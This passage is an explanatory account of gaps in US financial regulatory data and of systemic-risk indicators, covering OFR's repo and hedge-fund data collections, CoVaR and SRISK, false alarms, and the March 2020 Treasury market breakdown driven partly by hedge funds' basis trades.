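Before the crisis, some large banks could not promptly add up their exposures to a counterparty, partly because different databases recorded the same firm under different names. Suppose a bank's loan records show 20 owed by "A Securities Inc." and its derivatives records show 10 owed by "A Sec., New York". A computer that matches names will list two separate exposures instead of one exposure of 30. A regulator combining the records of many banks has the same problem on a much larger scale.

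The legal entity identifier (LEI) is a code unique to one legal entity and the same in every database and country. By 2012 the Office of Financial Research (OFR) was coordinating the American part of an international effort to create it. The code was in use within a few years, but adoption was patchy. In February 2017 OFR's director published a post in *From the Director* about the barriers to financial data standards.

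The clearing house at the centre of the repo market still did not have a full set of codes in 2019. When OFR required them in *Ongoing Data Collection of Centrally Cleared Transactions in the U.S. Repurchase Agreement Market* (2019), the clearing house's parent company asked for 420 days from the date the rule took effect, saying it might first need to file new rules with the SEC to make its members obtain codes. OFR agreed, which moved the deadline to June 2020, ten years after the Dodd-Frank Act. The clearing house also had to report firms' legal names and its own internal numbers for them until a year after that deadline, or indefinitely if it could not make its members obtain codes.

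Even a complete set of codes only identifies the parties to a transaction. Someone still has to collect the transactions.

### Hedge funds report for the first time

Before the crisis, regulators relied mainly on hedge funds' lenders to monitor the funds, although a lender did not necessarily know about a fund's other debts. The Dodd-Frank Act let the SEC, after consulting FSOC, collect data on private funds for assessing systemic risk. By November 2011, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had approved Form PF, a confidential report. The Office of Financial Research expected about 3,500 advisers to hedge funds and other private funds to file it, and described it as the first reporting of its kind.

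Form PF took less time than any other project in this section. Only two agencies had to agree on it, and the firms required to file it already had a regulator. It gave officials their first broad view of how much private funds borrowed and what kinds of assets they held.

The form was much less useful in a fast-moving market. Only the largest advisers had to file every quarter, weeks after the quarter had ended, and most others filed once a year. Advisers also reported mainly totals by type of asset, so regulators could see that funds as a group had borrowed heavily to buy Treasury securities, but not that one of them had faced a higher haircut that morning and was selling.

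### The Treasury market in October 2014

On 15 October 2014 the price of US government debt rose sharply and fell back within 12 minutes, and no one could explain why. The yield on the ten-year Treasury note, which falls when its price rises, dropped from 2.02 to 1.86 percent in a little over six minutes and was back at 1.99 percent five minutes later. The only notable news that morning was a weak retail sales report an hour earlier, which, judging by past experience, should have moved the yield by about 0.02 percentage points.

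Staff from the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the New York Fed, the SEC and the CFTC investigated, using records from two electronic trading platforms and the main futures exchange to compare that day with 16 others. They found no single cause, and published their findings nine months later in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Joint Staff Report* (2015). Principal trading firms, which trade their own money almost entirely by computer, had done more than half the trading. As prices swung, these firms cut the amounts they offered to buy or sell, while banks widened the gap between their buying and selling prices and for a time offered almost nothing for sale.

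Their records also omitted trades between dealers and customers. The CFTC routinely received the details of every trade in Treasury futures, including who had made it, but no agency received the equivalent for Treasury securities. According to the Federal Reserve (2018), officials had been unable even to measure the full size of the market. The agencies had met regularly in a joint working group on the Treasury market, formed in 1992 after a bidding scandal at the investment bank Salomon Brothers, but they still did not have the data.

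In May 2016 the Treasury and the SEC asked the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees securities brokers, to consider making its members report their Treasury trades. The SEC approved the plan in October, and reporting began on 10 July 2017, almost 33 months after the October 2014 swings in Treasury prices. At first only officials would see the reports, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Advent of Trade Reporting for U.S. Treasury Securities* (2017). Firms outside FINRA did not have to report trades with each other.

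The event served as a warning and did little damage, since trading never stopped and the yield ended the day only 0.06 percentage points lower. But officials ordered the data only after being surprised. OFR was not among the five agencies that signed the report, although the law gives it the job of investigating market disruptions. Its staff may have contributed through the Treasury.

### Repo data, from pilot to daily reports

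A week before the October jolt, OFR had announced a pilot project with the Federal Reserve to fill a gap in repo data. Runs by repo lenders had helped to destroy Bear Stearns and Lehman, yet six years later regulators had mandatory data on only one part of the market. That part was tri-party repo, in which a bank stands between borrower and lender and manages the collateral. The Federal Reserve supervises those banks and could require their records. For other repos, the pilot relied on data that firms volunteered.

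FSOC recommended a permanent collection in its annual reports for 2016 and 2017. OFR proposed a rule in July 2018, and all five organisations that sent substantive comments supported the idea. The Office of Financial Research (2019) announced the final rule on 12 February 2019, and daily reports began that October. OFR adopted the rule seven months after proposing it, so most of the delay came in the eight years between the Dodd-Frank Act and the proposal.

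The rule covers centrally cleared repo, in which a clearing house becomes the borrower to every lender and the lender to every borrower. OFR knew of only one clearing house large enough to qualify, the Fixed Income Clearing Corporation, which handled more than $1.7 trillion of repo a day. The company already held most or all of the required data, so collecting them there cost far less than asking every borrower and lender. The industry could also use the data to support a new benchmark interest rate to replace LIBOR, the discredited rate that had set payments on trillions of dollars of loans. That probably helps explain why nobody opposed the collection.

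OFR expected the data to show when a firm was in trouble. In some cleared trades, the borrower and lender do not know each other's identity, and the lender relies on the clearing house instead of the borrower. A firm can turn to these trades if its usual lenders become nervous, so a sudden increase in its anonymous borrowing would be a warning. To confirm it, a monitor would also have to see the firm's borrowing from its usual lenders shrink.

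Those loans could easily be missing from the data. The Office of Financial Research estimated that cleared repo made up about a quarter of the market and tri-party repo another quarter. The remaining half was mostly bilateral repo, which the two sides arrange directly without a clearing house. Hedge funds borrow heavily there, and lenders set haircuts case by case. OFR adopted a rule to collect data on this part only in May 2024 (*OFR Adopts Final Rule for Data Collection of Non-centrally Cleared Bilateral Transactions*, 2024). It had reasonably begun with the data that were easiest to collect, but a run like the one on A would be hardest to see in the part it left until later.

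In mid-September 2019, a few weeks before the cleared-repo reports began, overnight repo rates jumped far above the Federal Reserve's target. Companies were paying taxes and investors were paying for newly issued Treasury securities, which drained cash from the market. The New York Fed had to lend cash to bring rates down.

The New York Fed had its tri-party data that week, and the clearing house's parent group was voluntarily supplying some figures on cleared repo for the new benchmark rate. But the voluntary figures lacked several items that the new rule would require, most notably the identities of the borrowers and lenders. Officials could see the cleared rate climb, but they could not tell from those figures who was paying it or which lenders had pulled back.

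The September 2019 spike only partly fits the pattern of October 2014, when the agencies ordered data because they had been surprised. OFR had ordered the data seven months before the 2019 spike and was still waiting for them. Officials had known of the gap since the run on Bear Stearns.

### The case against OFR and the cuts

OFR drew opposition before it had collected much data. In 2013 it published a study of asset managers, the companies that invest money for pension funds and households. The Revolving Door Project's *Dino Falaschetti and the Decimation of the OFR* (2022) says the study effectively concluded that the industry posed a significant threat to financial stability. The industry and its allies in Congress replied that OFR had in effect fabricated the study to justify unfair regulation. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against corporate influence in government, is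 dismissive of this complaint.

Whether asset managers could threaten financial stability was open to reasonable dispute. An asset manager invests other people's money, so a fall in prices hurts its clients but does not bankrupt the manager as it would a bank with leverage of 25 to 1. But clients can withdraw, and a fund that must repay them quickly has to sell assets. The run on money market funds in 2008 had shown how much damage this can do. The answer depends on how fast clients withdraw and how far prices fall when funds sell, and OFR would have needed good data to estimate both.

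Republican critics in Congress wanted to abolish the office. The House passed a bill in 2017 that would have done so, and Senator Ted Cruz introduced others in 2019, 2021 and 2023, but none became law. Cruz argued that OFR repeated work done elsewhere and that nobody properly oversaw its fees. Critics also objected to the breadth of its data powers, because it could demand reports from any financial company without depending on Congress for its budget. Even firms that supported the repo collection worried about what would happen to their data. A securities industry association worried about how many agencies and people might have access. The clearing house's parent company asked for a way to check OFR's research for confidential information before publication. OFR said it might allow this but would not promise to.

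The charge of duplication had some basis in 2012, when GAO found that FSOC and OFR had not settled who was responsible for monitoring which risks. The charge is much weaker against the data projects, because before the 2019 rule no FSOC agency had full information on cleared repo, not even the SEC, which regulates clearing houses. The law also required OFR to use other agencies' data wherever it could. The objection about fees is harder to dismiss, because Congress has less power to correct an office it does not fund.

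OFR's defenders answer that each regulator looks mainly at its own firms and at present conditions, so an independent body has to look across all firms and further ahead. Brookings reports that dozens of former officials, academics and business leaders signed a letter to Congress in June 2025 arguing that closing the office would weaken the country's ability to keep the financial system stable. The signers included Bernanke, Yellen and OFR's first director, Richard Berner. The October 2014 report found that a single regulator often saw only part of the Treasury market, which supports the case for a view across agencies. It supports the case for OFR in particular less strongly, because other agencies did the analysis.

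OFR also had difficulty staying independent in practice. It sits inside the Treasury, and according to the Revolving Door Project, the Trump administration had the leaders of the Treasury and FSOC set OFR's priorities. OFR had also been reluctant to use its subpoena power because it expected companies to react angrily.

The administration began cutting the office in 2017. Its budget fell from $101 million that year to $83 million in 2018 and $75 million in 2019. Its staff, already well below the original target, fell from the equivalent of 214 full-time employees at the end of 2016 to 128 at the end of 2021. The Revolving Door Project's figures show that most of the budget cuts came before Dino Falaschetti became director in 2019, though the group puts much of the blame on him. He had earlier favoured closing the office. Fees on large banks funded the office, so the cuts did not save taxpayers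 money.

The reductions fell most heavily on the Data Center, which lost 81 percent of its funding between 2017 and 2021. Some of that drop may reflect reorganisation, since OFR now has a separate technology centre. The office published 7 studies and reports in 2021, down from 26 in 2016. Yet during the same years it launched its most important data project so far, the cleared-repo collection, with a much smaller staff than in 2016.

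## Indicators of financial vulnerability and whether they give warning

Repo records and hedge fund filings are useful only if a monitor knows which figures to watch and what levels are worrying. The Federal Reserve's approach comes from Adrian and colleagues, who look for persistent weaknesses in the financial system because shocks are hard to predict.

The main weaknesses on their list are leverage, maturity transformation (paying for long-term assets with short-term debt), interconnectedness and complexity. In a 2014 summary, Adrian and colleagues add a low price of risk, because asset prices have further to fall when investors accept little extra return for bearing risk. They look for these weaknesses in large financial firms, asset markets, households and ordinary businesses, and shadow banking (chains of lending without deposit insurance or access to central bank loans).

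No single score combines the results, so analysts have to work out how a shock would affect several weaknesses at once. They also need to know the relevant law and accounting rules, which can hide risks from anyone who looks only at the ratios.

### The Financial Stability Report

Federal Reserve staff assess these vulnerabilities every quarter. Since 2018 the Board of Governors has published its conclusions in the *Financial Stability Report*, which now appears twice a year. The report has four main headings, shown here with the assessments from the May 2026 edition.

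| Heading | Why it matters | Assessment in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asset valuations | Prices that are high relative to fundamentals can fall a long way | Elevated. Share prices were high relative to earnings |
| Borrowing by businesses and households | Heavy borrowers cut spending or default when their incomes fall | Moderate. Debt relative to output was at its lowest since the early 2000s |
| Leverage in the financial sector | Firms with little capital have to sell assets or stop lending after a loss | Notable. Hedge fund leverage was near its record, while banks had plenty of capital |
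| Funding risks | Investors who can withdraw at short notice may all do so at once | Moderate. Banks relied much less on uninsured deposits than in 2022 and early 2023 |

The thin capital and overnight repo of firms A and B would come under the last two headings. But their holdings of the same security do not fit neatly under any heading, because there is none for interconnectedness or complexity. The Federal Reserve considers how the four categories might interact, and it acknowledges that its approach can miss risks that are new or hard to quantify.

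Each issue also discusses possible shocks, drawing partly on a survey of people who work in financial markets. The survey results are a good reason not to rely on predicting shocks. No respondent named an oil shock as a risk to financial stability in the autumn of 2025, but 70 percent did the following spring. The main vulnerabilities changed little over the same months, with share prices still high and hedge funds still borrowing heavily.

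The share of contacts who named artificial intelligence as a concern also rose quickly, from 30 percent in autumn 2025 to 50 percent in spring 2026. It reached 87 percent in the survey for the November 2026 report, according to *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026). The contacts worried about cyberattacks, a fall in share prices and how companies were financing data centres.

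The November report also showed how a broad category can hide a problem in one part of it. The Federal Reserve still judged business and household borrowing to be moderate, and business debt was falling relative to output, according to Fan's (2026) summary for the Chinese business news site Yicai. Yet by October, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt to pay for data centres and other advanced computing, about five times the total for 2023. Schroeder reports that the commitments could exceed $3 trillion if guarantees and future leases are included. Private loans make the full amount hard to measure. Staff noticed this borrowing because they looked beyond the total, as Adrian and colleagues had recommended in 2014.

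### CoVaR

Economists have also tried to estimate how much one firm's troubles would endanger the rest of the system. Several of their measures use share prices, which are public and change every day.

One of the best known starts from value at risk, a standard measure of how much an investor could lose in a bad period. If a portfolio's weekly value at risk is 4 percent at the 5 percent level, it should lose more than 4 percent in only one week out of 20. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2011), in *CoVaR*, apply the idea to the whole financial system when a particular firm is in a particular condition. They then compare two conditions:

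**ΔCoVaR = the system's value at risk when the firm is in distress − the system's value at risk when the firm is in its normal (median) state**

Suppose the system's value at risk is 4 percent when a bank is in its normal state and 10 percent when the bank is in distress. The bank's ΔCoVaR is then 6 percentage points.

The measure assumes that shares which fell together in past bad periods will fall together in the next one. If they do, it can reveal connections that no regulator has recorded. For example, investors who knew roughly what A and B owned might have sold both firms' shares whenever mortgage securities fell. Both firms would then have a high ΔCoVaR, even if no one had inspected their books.

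ΔCoVaR does not show whether one firm would cause another's losses. Two banks that lend to the same industry can both have a high ΔCoVaR even if neither would suffer from the other's failure. An official deciding whether to rescue one of them needs to know whether its failure would cause losses at the other. The measure also cannot directly cover a hedge fund that has no traded shares.

In the published version of the paper, Adrian and Brunnermeier find that size, leverage, maturity mismatch and asset price booms help to predict ΔCoVaR. They use these characteristics to build a forward-looking version of the measure, whose value at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR that followed in the crisis. This is useful, given how calm markets were in 2006, but much of the danger remained unpredicted. Adrian and Brunnermeier also had the benefit of knowing how much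 damage leverage and short-term funding had done.

### SRISK

A second measure, SRISK, estimates how much capital a firm would lack after a severe fall in the stock market. Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, base it on the firm's size, leverage and risk. In its usual form,

**SRISK = kD − (1 − k)W(1 − L)**

where

- *D* is the firm's debt;
- *W* is the market value of its shares;
- *k* is the share of its assets that it should hold as capital;
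- *L* is the fraction of their value that its shares would be expected to lose in the crisis.

The formula follows from accounting. After the crisis the firm's equity is worth *W*(1 − *L*). It still owes *D*, so its assets are worth *D* + *W*(1 − *L*). It needs capital equal to *k* times those assets, and SRISK is that required capital minus the firm's remaining equity.

For example, a firm might have debt of 900, shares worth 50 that would lose half their value in a crisis, and a required ratio of 8 percent. In a crisis, its equity would fall to 25 and its assets to 925. It would need equity of 74, which is 8 percent of 925, so it would be short by 49. The formula gives the same answer, because 72 − 23 = 49. More than half of this shortfall exists before any crisis, since SRISK is still 26 when *L* is zero.

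SRISK assumes that share prices are a fair guide to a firm's capital and that *L* can be estimated from how its shares have behaved. It also counts all debt equally, so a firm that borrows overnight through repo, and could face a run the next day, has the same *D* as one that has borrowed the same amount through ten-year bonds.

The measure has an impressive record for 2008, at least in hindsight. Brownlees and Engle calculate that Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers were already among the largest contributors to systemic risk in the first quarter of 2005. The five did not include AIG, but four of them had failed or been rescued by mid-September 2008. An official with this list in 2005 would still not have known whether the crisis was months or years away, and a simpler list of large firms with high leverage might have contained many of the same names.

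Other researchers have criticized the calculation. Federal Reserve staff (2020) argue that SRISK is generally too low because it counts surpluses as negative shortfalls. If a firm would be short by 20 in one possible crisis and have 20 to spare in another, equally likely crisis, its average shortfall is zero, and so is its SRISK. But the surplus in one crisis can't cover the shortfall in the other, so the firm would need an average of 10 from outside. Iyengar, Luo and colleagues (2017) object that SRISK relies on share prices with little checking against firms' accounts. They propose a measure built from financial statements and test it on AIG's shortfall in 2008.

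### When the measures disagree

Measures of systemic risk can peak years apart even when they use market data on the same banks, so an official who consults several may get conflicting readings. Adrian and colleagues plotted three such measures for the six largest US bank holding companies. The average ΔCoVaR peaked at the end of 2008. A measure of how far each bank's shares would fall in a market-wide decline peaked in early 2009. The third, the cost of insuring against distress across the system, did not peak until late 2011.

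Measures can also rank firms differently, as with the firm in the SRISK example and a smaller one that has debt of 200 and shares worth 50.

| | Larger firm | Smaller firm |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 900 | 200 |
| Value of shares | 50 | 50 |
| Expected loss on shares in a crisis | 50% | 60% |
| SRISK | 49 | −2.4, which counts as zero |

The smaller firm looks riskier on expected share losses, while the larger one looks much riskier on SRISK. Both rankings are valid, but an investor in the shares would care about the expected loss, while a finance ministry that might have to supply capital would care about the shortfall. Officials therefore need to decide what they want to know before choosing a measure.

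### Measuring stress that has already begun

The Office of Financial Research's *OFR Financial Stress Index* combines 33 market variables every day, including interest rates, yield spreads and share valuations. It is positive when stress is above average and negative when it is below. Nobody can observe stress directly, so the OFR infers it from prices.

*The OFR Financial Stress Index* (2017) uses the dates of government interventions as a stand-in for periods of stress, and reports that the index identified those periods well. This shows that the index can recognise a crisis in progress, but the evidence is weakened because officials often intervene after seeing the same kinds of price movements that go into the index. The test also does not show that the index can warn of a crisis before markets react.

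The index was −2.127 on 22 April 2026, the day before the data cut-off for the May report, according to YCharts' *OFR Financial Stress Index*. The index is negative on most days because a few severe crises raise the average. CEIC's *United States OFR Financial Stress Index* gives a median of −2.331 for 2000 to 2025, so the April figure is fairly ordinary. The index reached 10.266 on 19 March 2020.

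In April 2026 markets were under little strain, but hedge funds were borrowing nearly as much as they ever had. Both can be true because a financial system can be vulnerable to a shock before one occurs. An official who watched only the stress index would have had no reason to ask about the borrowing.

### Tests of predictive power

Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt ran the broadest test of these measures in *Systemic Risk and the Macroeconomy* (2015). They collected 19 measures of systemic risk for the United States and Europe, covering several decades, and checked whether each could predict economic downturns.

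They looked mainly at bad outcomes instead of average ones. Suppose industrial production normally grows by 2 percent but shrinks by at least 1 percent in the worst fifth of cases. A rise in systemic risk might leave normal growth unchanged but make production shrink by at least 4 percent in the worst fifth. A forecast of average growth, like the Federal Reserve's in September 2008, would miss this change.

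In a preliminary draft, Giglio, Kelly and colleagues (2013) reported that individual measures of systemic risk had low predictive power. They then used statistical methods to build indexes from what the measures had in common. These indexes did help to predict the bad outcomes, including in data not used to build them. This makes sense if each measure picks up the same underlying risk along with a lot of noise, since combining the measures cancels some of the noise.

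A summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, says that swings in the share prices of financial firms were highly predictive of severe downturns, while swings in those of other firms had no predictive power. Chicago Booth's *How to Forecast an Economic Meltdown* says the indexes were of little use for predicting booms. The researchers also found that the Federal Reserve tends to cut interest rates when financial risk rises, but that this does not fully prevent the downturn.

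This is good evidence that financial indicators contain information about the economy, but it is less helpful for preventing a crisis. Large swings in bank shares usually mean investors are already worried, so the warning may come too late for banks to raise capital cheaply. A forecast that industrial production may fall sharply also does not show which firms are in danger or how their losses would spread.

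### Low readings in booms

Market prices were a poor guide to risk in the years before 2008. Adrian and colleagues point out that banks' official capital ratios were high, and that investors expected small swings in share prices and demanded very little extra return on risky corporate debt. These conditions probably helped cause the crisis by making it easy for firms to borrow more and for shorter periods.

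SRISK can be misleading in the same way. In the earlier example, the firm had debt of 900 and shares worth 50. If a boom doubles the value of its shares to 100 and investors are relaxed, the estimated loss on those shares in a crisis might fall from 50 to 30 percent. The firm's SRISK would then drop from 49 to about 8, although it has not repaid any debt. If the boom ends and the old values return, its SRISK goes back to 49.

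Some indicators avoid this problem. In valuation measures, unusually high prices and low risk premiums count as warnings. Supervisory stress tests partly avoid it too, because supervisors choose the scenario and do not have to accept investors' view of the risks. But balance sheets come out late, and low risk premiums can have innocent explanations. The extra return on long-term Treasury securities fell to record lows after 2008 largely because the Federal Reserve was buying bonds, not because investors had become reckless.

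### False alarms and rare crises

Even a good indicator will give many false alarms if crises are rare. Suppose crises begin in 4 of every 100 years, and a monitor can set the alarm to go off at a low or high reading.

| Alarm level | Alarms before the 4 crises | Alarms in the other 96 years | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 10 | 3 out of 13 |
| High | 2 | 4 | 2 out of 6 |

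At the low setting, the monitor catches three of the four crises, but more than three quarters of its alarms are false. The high setting gives fewer false alarms but misses two of the four crises. No setting avoids both missed crises and false alarms, and a better indicator reduces this trade-off without removing it.

Nobody knows these rates with any accuracy, because there have been so few large crises. If a country has had two crises in the period with good data, an indicator that gave warnings at random in half of all years would have a one in four chance of catching both. Among 22 such indicators, we would expect five or six to catch both. The study by Giglio and colleagues has an advantage because it tests the measures against many economic shocks instead of a handful of crises.

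It can also be hard to tell whether an alarm was false. Adrian and colleagues describe one measure of the extra return on risky corporate bonds that was very low in 1997, 2004–2005 and 2014. A severe crisis followed the 2004–2005 low within a few years, but the next shock on a comparable scale after 2014 was the pandemic in March 2020. Critics could call the 2014 reading a false alarm, while defenders could say that the weakness was real but no shock had yet tested it. Later events cannot settle this disagreement unless both sides agree on how long to wait.

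Warnings are also hard to judge when they help prevent a crisis. If regulators respond to a warning by making banks raise capital and no crisis follows, the warning looks wrong, and they will have trouble proving that it was right.

### What an official can do with a warning

An uncertain warning can justify a response that costs little enough. If 3 out of 13 warnings are right, and a precaution would prevent a loss of 10 in a crisis, then taking it saves about 2.3 per warning on average. It is worth taking if it costs 1 but not if it costs 5. Asking firms for more data or adding a scenario to the stress test costs little. Making all banks hold more capital costs more, though it helps against many kinds of shock.

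Adrian and colleagues suggest starting with measures aimed at the specific weakness, such as higher margins on short-term loans or tighter mortgage standards. They warn that these may eventually push the lending into less regulated firms. If the excesses are widespread, they think the central bank might also have to raise interest rates, which affects every borrower. These are substantial measures to take in response to a signal that is usually wrong.

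Officials can also use the indicators to decide which shocks to examine. In a speech, a Federal Reserve governor described staff briefings that consider a range of severe shocks and how each could spread. Staff can concentrate that work where leverage or short-term funding is high.

Fan reports that in the November 2026 figures, hedge funds' leverage was at its highest since the data began in 2013, and that a small number of funds accounted for much of it. The funds were using some of the borrowed money to trade Treasury securities. An official could reasonably conclude from this that a sudden rise in haircuts or margins might force large sales of Treasuries, and could question the biggest funds' lenders in advance. But the official could not tell from the leverage figures when lenders would ask for more protection, or how much the dealers could buy if the funds all sold at once.

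## How the Treasury market broke down in March 2020

In March 2020 many investors, including hedge funds with large debts, sold Treasury securities to dealers who had little room for them. Investors normally buy Treasuries when they are frightened, and interest rates on mortgages and company bonds depend on Treasury yields. For nearly two weeks the market worked so badly that the Federal Reserve had to buy Treasuries itself. By the end of the month it had bought more than $1 trillion worth.

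### From the first lockdowns to the Federal Reserve's purchases

US share prices reached a record on 19 February. Two days later Italy locked down several northern towns because of the new coronavirus, and investors began to sell shares and buy government bonds, as they usually do in a crisis. By early March Treasury yields had fallen to record lows at every maturity, according to the *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020) by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates the work of national financial authorities.

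Trading became more expensive before yields changed direction. Dealers sell securities for slightly more than they pay for them, and this difference, the bid-ask spread, is what investors pay to trade. The spread on older ten-year Treasury notes rose above its normal range on 6 March and reached 29 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) by 11 March, according to the Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents the mutual fund industry.

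Between 9 and 18 March, the ten-year yield rose by 0.64 percentage points while share prices kept falling. In *The Treasury market in spring 2020 and the response of the Federal Reserve* (2021), the economist Annette Vissing-Jorgensen rules out default risk and inflation as the main reasons for the rise. Investors sold Treasuries because they needed cash and Treasuries were what they could sell.

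The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March, and companies, households and funds tried to build up cash at once. The assets of money market funds that buy companies' debt fell by $125 billion, or about 11 percent, by the end of the month, and the commercial paper market shut down for several days. On 16 March the S&P 500 fell 12 percent, its worst day since 1987.

By then Treasuries were costly to trade and hard to price. Lorie Logan, a senior official on the New York Fed's trading desk, gives the main figures in *Treasury Market Liquidity and Early Lessons from the Pandemic Shock* (2020). Bid-ask spreads on off-the-run Treasuries, meaning all but the most recent issues, rose to almost 30 times their normal level. Even so, customers' daily trades with the main dealers rose from about $400 billion in February to a peak of about $650 billion.

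The prices of Treasury notes and Treasury futures, which normally move together, also moved apart. Barth and Kahn (2020) compare the two in *Basis Trades and Treasury Market Illiquidity*, a brief for the OFR. A Treasury future is a contract to deliver a note later at a price fixed today. An investor who buys the note and sells the matching future should earn about the same as on a short-term Treasury bill. Around 17 March, the trade returned about 2 percentage points a year more than the bill. On a contract with three months to run, that is a price gap of roughly 0.5 on a note worth 100.

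The Federal Reserve first offered dealers more repo loans. On 15 March it announced that it would buy large amounts of Treasuries, but the ten-year yield kept rising for three more days. The Fed stepped up its purchases on 19 March, and yields fell. The FOMC then told the trading desk to buy "in the amounts needed". According to Logan, the Fed bought about $1.6 trillion of Treasuries and $700 billion of mortgage securities from 13 March to 10 June.

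Vissing-Jorgensen concludes that the purchases, not the announcement, brought yields down. This makes sense if the sellers needed money at once, because a promise to buy later would not have given it to them. The evidence doesn't fully isolate the effect of the purchases, since the Federal Reserve also agreed on 19 March to supply dollars to nine more central banks, which may have reduced foreign selling. But she reports evidence against rival explanations, and the fall in mortgage securities yields also fits the timing of the purchases. The Financial Stability Board gives more credit to announcements, though it was also judging measures for many other markets.

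### How the basis trade works

Many of the hedge funds' sales came from one strategy. Pension funds and other asset managers like Treasury futures because they tie up little cash. Their demand tends to push the futures price above the price of the note that the contract will deliver. The difference is the basis, and a hedge fund can earn it in four steps:

1. It buys the note.
2. It sells a futures contract, promising to deliver the note on a set date.
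3. It borrows most of the note's price in the repo market, using the note as collateral, and renews the loan until that date.
4. It delivers the note, collects the futures price and repays the loan.

Barth and Kahn write the profit as

**F − P(1 + r)^T**

where *P* is the price of the note, *F* is the futures price, *r* is the repo rate for each period and *T* is the number of periods until delivery.

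Suppose a fund with capital of 3 buys a note for 100 and sells a futures contract at 100.5 for delivery in three months. Its repo lender applies a haircut of 2 percent, which is typical for Treasuries, and lends it 98. The fund pays the other 2 from its capital, posts the 0.5 margin that the futures exchange requires, and keeps 0.5 in cash. If interest on the loan comes to 0.4, the fund will make about 0.1. That is only 0.1 percent of the note's price but more than 3 percent of the fund's capital in three months, which is why basis traders borrow so much. With a 2 percent haircut, a fund could in principle hold Treasuries worth 50 times its capital.

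Now investors rush for safety. The note rises to 101, but the futures price rises more, to 102, and the basis widens from 0.5 to 1. The fund has gained 1 on the note and lost 1.5 on the futures contract. It has to pay the futures loss in cash straight away, although it can borrow a little more against the note. Because prices are swinging more, the exchange also raises the margin it requires by 30 percent.

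| | Before | After the basis widens |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the note | 100 | 101 |
| Futures price | 100.5 | 102 |
| The fund's capital | 3 | 2.5 |
| Haircut, at 2 percent | 2 | 2.02 |
| Futures margin | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| **Spare cash** | **0.5** | **−0.17** |

A half-point widening has taken a sixth of the fund's capital and all its spare cash. To cover the 0.17 shortfall, the fund has to close about 6 percent of its position by selling some of the note and buying back futures. If many funds do this together, they push the note's price down and the futures price up, which widens the basis again and causes further losses. If the repo lender also raised its haircut from 2 to 3 percent, the fund would need capital of 3.68 to keep the whole position, so it would have to close almost a third of it.

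The two prices have to meet on the delivery date, so a fund would still earn its 0.1 if it could hold the trade until then, but closing early makes the loss permanent.

The assumptions are close to what happened. Barth and Kahn report that margins on Treasury note futures rose by more than 30 percent between 28 February and 16 March, and that margins on longer-term bond futures more than doubled.

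Banegas, Monin and Petrasek (2021), in *Sizing hedge funds' Treasury market activities and holdings*, estimate from hedge funds' confidential Form PF filings that basis trades grew by $400 billion between 2018 and early 2020. Heavier government borrowing after the 2017 tax cuts and asset managers' growing demand for futures encouraged this growth, as did borrowing limits that were tighter for banks than for hedge funds. A bank that must hold capital equal to 5 percent of its assets can reach leverage of only 20 to 1, which is too little to make the trade's small profit worthwhile. The activity was also concentrated, with fifty funds holding 85 percent of large hedge funds' total Treasury exposure.

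### The other sellers

Hedge funds were one of several large groups of sellers. Banegas and colleagues compare their Form PF estimate with the Federal Reserve's quarterly accounts of who holds what.

| Investors | Net sales of Treasuries, January to March 2020 ($ billion) | Share of holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual funds | 266 | 20% |
| Foreign governments and central banks | 178 | 4% |
| Large hedge funds | 172 | 17% |
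| Households | 152 | 8% |
| Foreign private investors | 72 | 3% |

The rows overlap, so they don't add up to a total. The household category includes hedge funds based in the United States, and the foreign private category includes those based abroad.

Bond mutual funds let investors withdraw their money on any day, although many of the funds' bonds are hard to sell quickly. In mid-March investors worldwide took a record $109 billion out of bond funds in one week. The funds sold Treasuries to pay these investors and to prepare for more withdrawals. ICI's *Setting the Record Straight on Bond Mutual Funds' Sales of Treasuries* disputes the size of these sales. Commentators had used the Federal Reserve's figures to claim that mutual funds sold $260 billion of Treasuries in March. ICI estimates from its own survey that they sold less than half of that, including $101 billion by bond funds.

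ICI has an obvious interest in a low figure, but its argument about timing is harder to dismiss. It says bond funds were selling only $2 billion to $4 billion a day while the bid-ask spread was climbing to 29 basis points. If so, the funds probably did not start the trouble, though their later sales could have made it worse.

Foreign central banks sold Treasuries because they or their countries' banks and companies needed dollars. Estimates of total foreign sales in March vary widely. The Financial Stability Board gives almost $300 billion, with about a fifth from official institutions. Barth and Kahn give $257 billion, with more than half from official accounts. Exante Data's *2020 UST March Madness* gives $400 billion.

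The hedge fund industry's lobby group told critics that foreign investors had sold far more Treasuries than its members had, according to The News International's *US hedge funds under scrutiny over role in March bond market ructions*. But many hedge funds are legally based in the Cayman Islands, so official statistics count them as foreign. Cayman residents sold about $118 billion of Treasuries in March, according to Banegas and colleagues, who treat this as a rough guide to hedge fund selling. Some of the foreign sales the lobby group cited were therefore probably made by hedge funds rather than by central banks.

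### Why dealers could not absorb the sales

When an investor sells an older Treasury note, a dealer usually buys it and keeps it until another investor wants it. In March 2020, far more investors wanted to sell than to buy. Dealers had also started the month with unusually large holdings, and these grew as the selling continued.

Each purchase used up some of a dealer's capacity. Bank leverage rules ignore how safe an asset is, so a bank-owned dealer needs more capital even to hold more Treasuries. Dealers also set their own limits on how much they could lose if prices moved, so they had to hold less as prices swung more. Companies drawing on their emergency credit lines were competing for the same capacity. Many traders were also working from home for the first time.

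Dealers normally reduce their risk by trading with one another and with the computerised trading firms that had pulled back in October 2014. Those firms have little capital and rarely hold positions overnight, and their share of trading fell again in March 2020. The number of ten-year notes that traders offered to buy or sell at quoted prices dropped by 93 percent from its February average, according to IMF figures cited by the Financial Stability Board.

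It is unclear how much of this was due to regulation. The Financial Stability Board leaves open whether banks could not use more of their balance sheets or chose not to. Logan points out that dealers handled far more trades than usual. The increase was still less than their customers needed.

Dealers had limited capacity to buy, so each group's sales made it harder for the others to sell. A dealer that had just bought notes from a central bank could buy fewer from a hedge fund. This makes it difficult to divide the blame by comparing how much each group sold.

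### The dispute over hedge funds

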